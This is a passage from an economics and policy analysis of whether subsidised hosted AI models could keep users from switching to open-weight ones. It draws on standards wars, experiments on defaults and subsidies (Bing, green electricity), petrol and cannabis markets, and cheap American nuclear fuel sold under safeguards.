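The Navy's researchers compared first and last scores for the Dvorak typists, but averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement almost in half. Dvorak also held the patent on his keyboard and, according to the professor who ran the later General Services Administration trial, conducted the Navy trial himself. The General Services Administration trial had a better design, but with ten people in each group it was too small to settle a difference of a few percent.

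Kay (2011) replied in *Separating Myth from Probability* that Liebowitz and Margolis had themselves cited three studies in which Dvorak was 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. Kay argued that a standard with even a small advantage should win in an open market unless something blocks it. But the time it takes to relearn typing may be enough to explain why Dvorak didn't. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist would need another 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to make up that time.

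Beginners don't face that cost, and computers have since removed the hardware problem. As early as the 1980s, Apple's IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak. Few people have switched to Dvorak, which suggests that its advantage is small or that shared habits are strong. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's laboratory study of competing products, quoted in *Battle of the Keys* (2021) on the history blog Jane Takes On History, found no lasting lock-in to a worse product.

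QWERTY is therefore good evidence that habit can protect a standard from a slightly better rival for more than a century, but not that it would protect a hosted model from a rival at a fraction of the price. The layout's success also didn't give Remington control of typists, because other manufacturers copied it. Rival hosts can copy the request format of a popular AI service just as easily.

### VHS and Betamax

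Sony put its Betamax home video recorder on sale in Japan in spring 1975. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in October 1976. Neither machine could play the other's tapes. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, give annual production for both groups of manufacturers:

| Year | Betamax machines (thousands) | VHS machines (thousands) | Betamax share of the two |
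|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 0.3% |

Sony's early lead was tiny compared with the later market. By the end of 1977 the two groups had made about 1.1 million machines, little more than 1% of what they would make by the end of 1984. Network effects were also weak at first. Most people bought a recorder to tape television programmes and watch them later, and in the late 1970s three quarters of American owners bought no pre-recorded tapes, so it hardly mattered which format their neighbours had.

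JVC won the early years of the format war largely through licensing. Sony wanted partners that could build their own Betamax machines, and in 1975 it turned away Hitachi, which would have needed Sony to supply the machines. JVC supplied finished recorders for Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi to sell under their own names, and let its partners help develop the format. It then signed up most of the large European brands not committed to a third format from Philips. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, invested so heavily in factories that by 1978 the VHS group had about two thirds of Japan's production capacity.

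Recording time helped persuade RCA, one of the two leading American television brands, to choose VHS. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS machine for two. Sony matched this within five months, but one of its new models was incompatible with the one-hour Betamax. RCA then asked for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita assigned seventy engineers to the problem, doubled the time to four hours in two months, and won the contract. Several other American brands followed RCA because they expected VHS to win.

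VHS and Betamax recorders sold at similar prices for most of the contest, though in 1977 Zenith paid Sony $100 more per Betamax machine than RCA paid Matsushita for VHS. When RCA cut its retail price that August, Sony and Zenith took more than two months to match it. Cusumano and colleagues found that neither format held more than a brief advantage in features, price or picture quality.

Film rental turned VHS's lead into lock-in. Sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled each year from 1982 to 1986, and shops stocked mainly VHS because more customers had VHS machines. Zenith switched from Beta to VHS in 1984. Sony's group had by then made almost 21 million machines, yet its production fell by 44% in 1985 and by 67% in 1986. Beta's many existing users weren't enough to attract new customers once films and manufacturers had moved to VHS. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have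 won in the long run even without rental, though nobody can test that.

JVC gave up control of VHS to win the format war. It thought Matsushita's four-hour mode spoiled the picture but could not prevent it. According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, JVC also earned little on its investment because it shared the technology so openly. Sony had guarded its own format more closely, and in 1988 it began making VHS recorders. An AI company that licensed other hosts to spread its service would face a similar choice between control and wider adoption.

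### Linux against Unix and Windows

Linux is an operating system that anyone can copy, change and run without paying for a licence. Linus Torvalds released the first version in 1991. Companies such as Sun Microsystems sold proprietary versions of Unix with their own expensive computers. Linux displaced those versions on most servers, but it never came close to displacing Windows on office and home computers.

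Compatibility explains part of the difference. Torvalds modelled Linux on Unix, so programmers could move most Unix software to it with modest changes, and administrators already knew the commands. Linux also ran on cheap PC hardware. Windows programs generally would not run on Linux, and most people bought PCs with Windows already installed. Switching to Linux was therefore much easier from Unix than from Windows.

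Open-source and commercial software also suited different users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) uses the history of open-source software to judge how cheap Chinese models will affect American AI companies. The organisations that gained most from free software had their own engineers, ran it at very high volume, or had to keep data on their own premises. They wanted to inspect and repair the code without waiting for a supplier, and to avoid paying for each user. Everyone else wanted a finished product and someone to call when it failed.

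Taboga expects AI to divide in the same way, because few customers have the chips and staff to turn published weights into a working service. But Linux spread beyond people who could install it themselves as companies began to package and support it. Even Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, now offers it on its Azure cloud service. Third-party hosts now run open-weight models for customers, so those who lack the skill to host the models themselves may still be able to use them instead of closed ones.

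Taboga also points out that proprietary software companies survived because cheap components increased demand for everything around them. This is less reassuring for the control strategy than for investors, because a provider's sales can grow while a rising share of all use moves to systems it can't monitor. The organisations that left first, which had skilled staff and very large workloads, resemble the AI customers that would be most expensive to keep with a subsidy.

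Taboga acknowledges a limit to the comparison. Volunteers did much of the early work on Linux, whereas open-weight models come from companies that pay for expensive training runs and publish the weights for strategic reasons. If those companies stopped publishing them, existing models would remain available but might soon fall behind.

### Android: free code and controlled services

Google's Android comes closest to the strategy, because Google gave away the operating system and kept control of the parts that made it useful. Anyone may copy and alter Android's basic code, but phone makers need a licence to include Google's Play Store, where most users outside China get their apps. They also need permission to include Google Play Services, a background program that provides other apps with functions such as notifications, location and sign-in. An app built around these functions may lose features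 or stop working on a phone without Play Services. A manufacturer can therefore use Android for free and still be unable to sell a competitive phone in most countries without Google's approval.

The licence also restricted what else a manufacturer could sell. According to *Google and abuse of dominance*, a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, companies that wanted the Play Store had to promise not to develop or sell devices running an unapproved version of Android, known as a fork. EUbusiness reports the European Commission's finding that this ruled out "even a single" such device. The clause prevented multi-homing, because a manufacturer that tried a fork on one cheap model would have risked losing Google's apps on every other phone it sold, which could be as damaging as leaving Google's platform altogether.

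Google argued that the rule kept Android from splitting into incompatible versions. The Commission rejected that defence because the rule also deprived competitors of devices on which to offer their own apps (Skadden, *EU Fines Google €4.34 billion for Alleged Abuse of Dominant Position*, 2018). The decision also covered Google's terms for its search engine, and it gave the company 90 days to stop (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2018). Google then let manufacturers in Europe sell forks alongside phones with its apps, and began to charge for those apps. The case ended in July 2026, when the EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal and left a fine of about €4.1 billion in place (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

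Google's contractual control over Android manufacturers lasted less than a decade in Europe, but no Android fork has become a major rival there since. Play Services and the supply of apps seem to keep manufacturers on Google's version even without the contractual restriction. An AI provider that gave low prices only to customers who used no open-weight models would be imposing a similar restriction, and would have to persuade regulators that safety was a better justification than Google's, which was avoiding fragmentation.

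### What Huawei did after 2019

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei, a Chinese company that was then one of the world's three largest phone makers, on a trade blacklist, which stopped Google from supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. But neither Google nor the government could take back Android's published code, and Huawei kept using it with its own app store and background services. In August 2019 Huawei launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, as an alternative to Android for the Chinese market (Shen, South China Morning Post). Early phone versions could run Android apps, but Huawei removed that ability in a version released in 2024.

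By April 2026 more than 55 million phones ran HarmonyOS, according to The Star's *Huawei's HarmonyOS on more than 55m phones* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives its share of phone sales:

| Share of phones sold | Third quarter 2024 | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmonyOS in China | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| Android in China | 69% | 69% | 60% |
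| Apple's iOS in China | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| HarmonyOS worldwide | 4% | 4% | 5% |

Almost all of that worldwide share comes from China. In the *Narrative* accompanying a forecast of phones in use up to 2029, TechInsights describes HarmonyOS as limited to mainland China and expects it to remain so.

Google's services locked in Huawei's customers abroad but not those in China. The Play Store has never operated in mainland China, so Chinese customers already used local app stores and lost little when Huawei lost Google in 2019. Customers elsewhere lost apps they relied on every day. Google's services therefore gave the US government power over Huawei's foreign business, and seven years later Huawei still has no substitute that sells widely abroad.

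The same act ended that power in Huawei's home market. While Huawei had Google's apps, it had little reason to spend heavily on a separate system with few apps. Losing them removed its reason to stay with Android. It now has a system that no American company can withdraw, and restoring access would probably not persuade it to depend on Google again. Its main Chinese competitors kept their access and still use Android. At least in this market, seeing Huawei lose access did not lead most of the others to leave, although they may have made preparations that sales figures don't show.

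American chip controls also damaged Huawei's phone business from 2020, so the loss of Google doesn't explain everything that happened abroad. Within China, the government's promotion of domestic software has been another factor. The American government forced the cutoff. Google had a commercial interest in keeping Huawei as a customer, and no promise it made could have bound the government. Foreign customers of a hosted AI model would have the same reason to doubt that their access would last, however reliable the provider had been.

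### Why some lock-in lasted longer

The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian offer a way to compare these cases. *The art of standards wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) defines a standards war as a battle for market dominance between incompatible technologies. *Standards wars* (Varian, 1998), a set of lecture slides, classifies these wars by whether each technology works with what people already have. If both do, they are rival evolutions. If neither does, they are rival revolutions. If only one does, the war is evolution against revolution.

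| Established product | Kind of war | How long the lock-in lasted | What weakened it | Who controls users now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY, against Dvorak | Evolution against revolution | Since the 1890s | Nothing so far | Nobody |
| VHS, against Betamax | Rival revolutions | About two decades | Discs replaced tape | Nobody; JVC had shared the format |
| Proprietary Unix, against Linux | Close to rival evolutions | Roughly a decade after Linux appeared | A free and largely compatible system | Mostly cloud and support companies, in part |
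| Windows on PCs, against Linux | Evolution against revolution | Since the early 1990s | Phones and web services reduced its importance | Microsoft, on PCs |
| Google's Android outside China, against forks and HarmonyOS | Evolution against revolution for phones without Google's services | Since about 2010 | EU law, and US sanctions in Huawei's case | Google, through its services |

Lock-in lasted where switching meant abandoning skills or software, even when the challenger was free. It failed most clearly where customers could keep most of their software, as they could when moving from Unix to Linux. Switching between hosted and open-weight models that accept the same requests is more like moving from Unix to Linux than from Windows to Linux. A provider could make switching harder by tying its model to its own tools and stored data, so that a customer who left would have to rebuild much more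 than a line of code. Such ties might not hold every customer, since *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) counts converters and the use of several systems among the ways customers can get around incompatibility.

Shapiro and Varian also identify seven assets that help a company win, which course slides from National Chiao Tung University (2006) list as existing users, intellectual property, the ability to innovate, being first, manufacturing, complementary products and reputation. Sony was first with Betamax and had the better reputation, but lost to a group with more factories and more films. Google's strength was its complementary products, the apps and the services behind them. The leading AI companies have reputation and many users, but those assets weren't enough for Betamax to win. Much therefore depends on whether other companies' products come to need their particular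 models.

A dominant product can also matter less once people start using a new kind of product instead. Windows still dominates PCs, but many people now do on a phone what they once did on a PC. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson studied how IBM and Microsoft, each dominant in one market, entered the next one. Both set up independent units that did well at first. As the units grew, they clashed with the established business over shared resources, and both companies eventually gave the established business control, which crippled the new one. Lock-in to today's hosted chatbots and coding tools might not carry over to whatever replaces them.

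The owners who kept control supplied something that users needed continuously. Remington and JVC sold machines that worked without further help from the seller, as a downloaded model does. Google's apps and services need regular contact with its servers, and Google kept control even after it lost its strictest licence terms. The provider of a hosted model has an even greater advantage of this kind, because every answer comes from its computers. But Google's hold was strong only where people had no adequate replacement for its services. Huawei could leave in China because people there already had one.

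## Experiments on prices and defaults

Unlike the market histories, an experiment can isolate the effect of a low price or a default by changing it for some people but not others. The experiment closest to the control strategy is about search engines.

### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid Google users to try Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and tracked whether they kept using it. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited American adults from Prolific, an online survey panel, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to groups.

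| Group | What happened | Bing's share of searches during the payment | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Saw unrelated instructions about bookmarks | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | Had to choose a default search engine, with help in setting it | No payment | 2.5% |
| Two-week payment | Could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for 14 days, then had to choose a default again | 60% | 22% |
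| Two-day payment | Could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, with no later prompt | 73% | About 40% |

Asking Google users to choose a search engine had almost no effect, so most were not staying out of laziness. Paying them to use Bing had a large effect, and part of it lasted. Among those who accepted the two-week offer and met its conditions, Bing's share was 38% in the week after the payment ended and still 35% at the end of the study, even though the second survey reminded them how to switch back. In a sample of those who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. A temporary subsidy can therefore leave a lasting habit.

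The two-day payment led more people to keep using Bing than the two-week payment did, partly because more people accepted the shorter offer. But even among those who accepted, 46% of the two-day group still used Bing after two months, against 35% of the two-week group. This is probably because nobody asked the two-day group to choose again. Of those who still used Bing, 42% had forgotten to switch back or thought it too much effort, while 38% preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine, and that the effort of switching hardly matters to the rest. These results suggest that a subsidy has the most lasting effect when nothing prompts people to reconsider their choice.

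The three payments also show how quickly the cost rises once the marginal users have moved. The last two columns below are calculated from the results, assuming that Bing's share equals the share of people paid.

| Payment for two weeks | Bing's share | Cost per 100 people offered it | Cost per additional user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 31% | $31 | $1 |
| $10 | 64% | $640 | $18 |
| $25 | 74% | $1,850 | $121 |

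Raising the offer also means paying more to everyone who would have accepted less, which is why the last ten users cost so much. About a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25. A subsidy for hosted AI would probably produce the same pattern, with many users switching for very little money and the rest refusing any reasonable payment.

The study made a similar offer to some of the few people who began as Bing users, paying them $10 to use Google. Google's share of their searches rose to 59% while the payment lasted, then fell to 16%, compared with 18% in the group that had only made an active choice. The payment had no lasting effect, apparently because Bing users already knew what Google was like. This is weak evidence, with only 65 people in the two groups together, but it fits the rest of the study, in which the lasting effect came from people discovering that they had underrated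 a product.

That is a problem for the control strategy. The best-known hosted models are more like Google than Bing in that buyers already know them, so most buyers would learn little from a discount. Many firms have never tried open-weight models, and a free trial of those might win more lasting customers.

In another part of the experiment, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people paid to use Bing. They rated its quality lower than other paid users did, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could have been due to chance, though the true drop could also have been as large as nine points. Providers may therefore have some room to lower quality or refuse more requests before customers switch.

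Allcott and colleagues also used their results to simulate policies for the whole American desktop market. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with a search engine they strongly disliked. A screen asking new Chrome users to choose a search engine would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default and later asking people to choose would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. For AI, this suggests that developers could test whether users have come to prefer a default or have stayed despite disliking it by reminding them that they can leave and counting how many do.

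### Green electricity as the default

Search engines are free, so the experiment could not show whether people will pay more to stay with a default, but a trial with electricity contracts can. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran a randomised trial in which some German households had to ask for renewable electricity and others got it unless they declined. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*, the trial included nearly 42,000 households, and the green contract cost about $21 a year more. About 7% of households took the green contract when they had to ask for it, and about 70% did when it was already selected.

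Where households had to ask for green power, local support for the Green party predicted who would buy it. Where green power was the default, that support no longer predicted who bought it, so the default also enrolled people with no particular interest in the cause. Follow-up experiments suggested that these people had not just overlooked the choice. Lotz's explanation was that people find it easy not to seek out a good deed but uncomfortable to reject one. Lotz also warned against reading too much into the size of the effect, because green power was extremely cheap in this case.

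The extra cost was small, and the house received the same electricity either way. However, users can notice differences between a hosted model and a self-hosted one, such as refusals and having to send data to another company. Buyers are also unlikely to feel guilty about turning down a monitored service.

Swiss firms stayed with a green default almost as often as households did. *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2017) covers 241,994 existing customers of a Swiss supplier that made local hydropower the default in 2016. The share of households on renewable power rose from 2.6% to 88.6%. Among 7,889 businesses, it rose from 0.8% to 83.6%.

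In the same year that it changed the default, the supplier also cut the extra charge for renewable power from three centimes per kilowatt-hour to one. Conventional power for businesses became cheaper at the same time, so a business that did nothing paid about 12 centimes by day both before and after the switch. It therefore had no price-related reason to review its contract. Because there was no comparison group, nobody can say how many customers would have chosen renewable power at the lower price without the default.

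Still, a business could have saved about 8% by opting out, and its size made little difference to whether it did. Liebe and colleagues divided the businesses into four groups by consumption, and the effect of the default was between 81 and 83 percentage points in each. A business that used a million kilowatt-hours a year gave up roughly 10,000 francs by staying. This suggests that large buyers don't always leave first, at least when the saving is a small part of the price. The saving was much larger, at 88%, in the earlier example of a firm choosing between AI models at $2.00 and $0.25 per million tokens.

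The effect also lasted in a later study of two Swiss suppliers. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) found that about 80% of households and businesses stayed with the green default, and that this share was largely stable for at least four years. Defaults may be less persistent for AI, because electricity changes little from year to year, while AI buyers hear about a new model every few weeks and have a reason to compare prices again each time.

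### The dispute over average effects

These studies might be unusual successes. Researchers check for this with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and usually measures effects in standard deviations so that different outcomes can be compared. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

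Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a negative one. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental decisions. They also worked better when people took the default as advice, or felt that they already had the preselected option and would lose it by choosing another. A firm that distrusts an AI provider or its government will not take the default as advice, and may be suspicious of it.

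Averages like this can be too high if failed studies go unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they caution that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites more recent policy studies in which making donation the default did not increase donations.

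Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options and prices alone. Nudges include defaults, reminders and simpler forms. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and reported an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. For changes to the structure of a decision, the category that includes defaults, they estimated an effect of 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and called the evidence inconclusive. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also got averages close to zero, but named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title.

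The corrections have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, while the corrected models imply almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. This is because the models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which would require many unpublished negative results to fill its left half. If most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones, the published data would look much the same with few results missing. The site's own method drops the bell-curve assumption and uses only the positive results. It gives an average effect of 0.37 for those results, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60.

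Newer work outside that dataset mostly supports scepticism about nudges as a whole. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of attempts to change people's environmental behaviour without paying them. The average effect was zero after correction, though the evidence from the eleven estimates labelled nudges slightly favoured a real effect. Kaiser and colleagues combine 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and similar measures, and their average effect falls from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, according to an abstract listed by New Economics Papers (2025).

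These averages are of little use for predicting the effect of a particular default. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that the original and corrected averages are equally meaningless because they mix such different interventions. The largest effect in the Mertens data, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions. Replication Index explains that many customers finished the dish and so got identical scores, which made the standard deviation tiny and inflated the effect. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. The German and Swiss results are more useful here than any average because both concern a contract with a price. To learn what a default would do for hosted AI, a government would have to try it in some offices and not in others.

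### When the safer option became free or cheaper

Outside experiments, several safer products have become free, or cheaper than the products they were meant to replace. Nobody assigned these prices at random, and laws or penalties also favored the safer products, so these cases show what a combination of measures achieved.

A website needs a digital certificate to encrypt its traffic. Most owners used to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began offering free certificates to the public, with software that installed and renewed them automatically. The share of pages loaded in Firefox that were encrypted rose from about 40% to about 80% in four years. Hosting companies such as WordPress.com switched encryption on for all their customers, so many site owners never made a decision. Sites that nobody maintained were probably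 the most likely to stay unencrypted.

Google also penalised unencrypted sites. It had given encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search rankings since 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled every unencrypted page "not secure". Free certificates made this much easier for Google to do, since owners who disliked the label could remove it for free. The case shows how much a zero price, automation and mild pressure can achieve together. But encryption took nothing away from site owners, so *k*, in the terms used earlier, was close to zero. Encryption protected their visitors from outsiders, whereas a hosted model lets an outsider see the user's work.

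Britain began to tax unleaded petrol less than leaded petrol in 1987 and widened the gap over the next two years. Unleaded went from almost nothing to about a third of petrol sales by 1990. Drivers whose cars could already use it, sometimes after a small adjustment, had the most to gain. Owners of older cars that relied on lead to protect their engines mostly did not switch. European law also required countries to make unleaded petrol available, and from 1993 its emission limits meant that new petrol cars needed catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins. Leaded petrol stayed on general sale until it was banned at the start of 2000. The tax difference quickly persuaded drivers who could switch easily, but the rest stopped using leaded petrol only as their old cars wore out or the law removed the choice.

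In the United States, drivers could save money by breaking the rule. Most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters and could legally use only unleaded petrol, but leaded petrol was a few cents a gallon cheaper. Surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded. Some owners had widened the filler pipe, which manufacturers had made too narrow for the leaded nozzle. If people will damage their own cars to save a few cents a gallon, a rule requiring firms to use hosted models won't be enough to make them comply when self-hosting is much cheaper.

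Canada's legal cannabis market is the closest of these cases to the control strategy, because the state wanted buyers to move from a supply it could not inspect to one it could. Legal sales began in October 2018, and legal cannabis cost more at first. At the end of 2019, buyers reported to Statistics Canada that they paid an average of about $10 a gram for legal cannabis and less than $6 for illegal. Even so, about half of users in 2019 reported getting at least some of their cannabis legally, so some people will evidently pay more for a product that is tested, labelled and lawful.

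Legal prices later fell and many more shops opened. By 2023, about seven in ten users reported buying legally, although surveys have not always asked the question in the same way. Lower prices probably helped, but buying legally also became more convenient, since Ontario, the most populous province, had no physical legal shops until April 2019. Illegal sellers faced penalties throughout. Some people who still bought illegally wanted products that legal shops could not sell. For example, a legal package of edibles can contain at most 10 milligrams of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, which is little for a heavy user. Similarly, when a controllable AI model refuses a request, the user may turn to a less controllable one, which is legal to use.

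Surveys of cannabis users also miss multi-homing, because they count someone who usually buys from a shop but sometimes from a dealer as a legal customer.

### Firms that choose deliberately

Unlike most of these people, a firm buying AI usually compares suppliers before it commits, and it reviews the decision when a contract ends or a bill arrives. The search experiment suggests that the review matters more, because fewer people kept Bing when the researchers made them choose again. A purchasing department makes a firm do the same every year or so.

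*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, reports that nudges such as defaults work about equally well whether people decide automatically or deliberately, and whether or not anyone tells them about the nudge. It finds that the effect depends on whether people already wanted the option. A default might therefore persuade a careful firm that is content with a hosted model, but not one that wants to keep its data in-house.

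Firms can also be slow to act on good evidence. eBay showed publicly that advertising against searches for its own name was largely a waste of money. Rao and Simonov estimate that only 11% of firms in eBay's position responded by no longer buying such advertisements. Most firms had at some point changed their advertising enough to measure its effect, yet those whose advertisements worked were no more likely to keep buying them than those whose advertisements didn't. Rao and Simonov suggest that the employees who run the advertising have different interests from the firm. Staff who chose an AI supplier may likewise be reluctant to show that a cheaper one would have been good enough.

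Who makes the choice within a firm also matters. Most employees use whatever software their employer has installed. Allcott and colleagues note that participants in their search experiment did not sign up on employer-managed devices, so the study may understate how hard institutional defaults are to leave. By contrast, a few engineers may choose the firm's AI supplier. They can test two models in an afternoon, but have little reason to do so unless the firm uses a lot of AI.

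There is the least evidence about the large price gaps that such companies face. Most people kept the default when it cost the German households $21 a year more, the Swiss businesses about 9% more, and the search users nothing extra. None of these studies tested what happens when the alternative costs a fraction as much. The American drivers broke the law to save a few cents a gallon, which suggests that some buyers would not wait for the contract to end.

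## Nuclear fuel under safeguards: cheap supply as a state policy

From the mid-1950s, the United States did with nuclear fuel roughly what the control strategy proposes for AI. It sold enriched uranium cheaply to friendly states that accepted inspection, which left them little reason to build their own enrichment plants. The buyers were governments and large electricity companies that planned decades ahead, customers that should be the hardest to keep with a low price.

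### Why enrichment was the step to control

Ordinary reactors run on uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most reactors need fuel that is about 3% uranium-235, and bombs need about 90%. Enrichment raises the share by separating uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. The American plants did this by pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross a little faster. Customers pay for enrichment by the separative work unit (SWU), and enriching fuel for a large reactor takes roughly 100,000 SWU a year.

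A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators enrich the uranium further. A country that buys enriched fuel has no such plant, and the fuel is too dilute for a bomb. Plutonium is a separate danger because it forms inside any uranium reactor, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the used fuel. The United States therefore exported reactors and fuel but not the technology for enrichment or reprocessing.

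### What the United States offered

President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and a 1954 law made it possible. *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby 1979), a study for the US Department of Energy, counts 22 cooperation agreements with foreign governments in 1955 alone. The agreements generally required safeguards, which were records and inspections designed to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The United States also kept the right to approve any reprocessing of its fuel and any transfer to a third country. Because a reactor needs fresh fuel about once a year, the United States could also punish a breach by stopping deliveries. The provider of a hosted AI model can similarly monitor its use, refuse requests and withdraw access.

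American reactors created demand for enriched uranium, whereas British, French and Canadian designs of the time ran on natural uranium. Westinghouse and General Electric had sold 19 reactors abroad by the end of the 1960s, some with loans or guarantees from the US government's Export-Import Bank. Each reactor's owner would have to buy enriched uranium for decades, and for years the United States was the only country selling it on a large scale.

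The fuel was cheap largely because the military had already paid for the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran them, set a price of $26 per separative work unit in 1967 and guaranteed a ceiling of $30, adjusted for the cost of electricity and labour (Montange 1986, *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*). Customers did not have to pay for most of the capacity that the military no longer used. A newcomer would have had to recover the whole cost of a new plant, which the AEC estimated in 1973 would cost $1.5 billion and take about eight years to build.

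Most customers chose what the AEC called a requirements contract, which could last thirty years. The AEC promised to enrich as much uranium as a particular reactor needed, up to a limit, and the customer could fix the delivery schedule as little as six months ahead. Customers had no minimum purchase, so they didn't have to pay for unwanted fuel if the reactor was built late. In return, they promised not to buy enrichment for that reactor from anyone else.

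After President Nixon asked the AEC in 1969 to run its plants more like a business, the agency proposed to charge what a private company would, including a profit. Congress stopped this by passing a law that limited prices to recovering the government's costs. Foreign buyers therefore had unusually good protection against being overcharged once they depended on American fuel. But the law did not guarantee that the AEC would accept future orders, or that the political conditions attached to the fuel would stay the same.

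### How the near-monopoly ended

In 1979, American contracts still covered about 90% of enrichment demand outside the communist countries, but many customers had already arranged to leave.

| Year | American and Canadian policy | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany sign Urenco's founding treaty |
| 1971 | The US offers to share enrichment technology, on terms that protect its own sales | France buys enrichment from the Soviet Union |
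| 1972 | | France and its partners set up Eurodif |
| 1973 | The AEC replaces its flexible contracts with rigid ones | |
| 1974 | The AEC stops taking orders; Canada tightens its export rules after India's nuclear test | |
| 1976 | | Urenco makes its first commercial deliveries |
| 1977 | Canada withholds uranium from Europe and Japan | |
| 1978 | The US reopens its order book but passes a stricter export law | German and Spanish customers begin cancelling American contracts |
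| 1979 | | Eurodif begins deliveries |

The three Urenco governments signed their treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970, more than four years before the AEC stopped taking new orders. American fuel was then cheap, plentiful and available on easy terms, but European companies had begun to export reactors in competition with American ones, and they disliked depending on their competitors' government for fuel. Neff and Jacoby add that the AEC's plans to commercialize enrichment made it harder for foreigners to distinguish American security policy from efforts to win sales. The 1971 offer to share technology made matters worse, because the United States seemed likely to gain more knowledge than it shared and insisted on keeping access to every market.

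In 1973 the AEC, which expected a huge expansion of nuclear power, replaced its requirements contracts. Customers now had to commit eight years before the first delivery for a reactor and then keep a firm schedule ten years ahead, with heavy penalties for cancelling. The AEC also dropped the guaranteed price ceiling. The new contracts moved most of the risk of a delayed or cancelled reactor from the government to the customer.

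Europeans were not keen. GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress, reported in 1975 that many European utilities wanted to stay free to buy from Urenco and Eurodif. At the end of May 1974, the AEC's Brussels office expected requests for only seven reactors. A month later, when the deadline for signing came, it had 33. The oil crisis had sped up plans for nuclear power, and Urenco's plants were running late. The AEC's order book then looked like this:

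| | Reactor capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Contracts already signed | 273,000 |
| Requests still waiting | 91,000 |
| Total demand | 364,000 |
| The most the AEC's plants could supply | 320,000 |
| Shortfall | 44,000 |

The AEC stopped signing long-term contracts because the law forbade it to sell more than it could produce. It made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran, to which Nixon had promised fuel for diplomatic reasons. If the AEC had served everyone else in order of application, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of 33. Instead, the AEC moved six contracts from Japan to other customers, five of them European. It gave 45 foreign applicants only contracts that depended on whether American regulators would let reactors burn recycled plutonium. Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers whatever the regulators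 decided, but customers had learned that their access to fuel could depend on politics.

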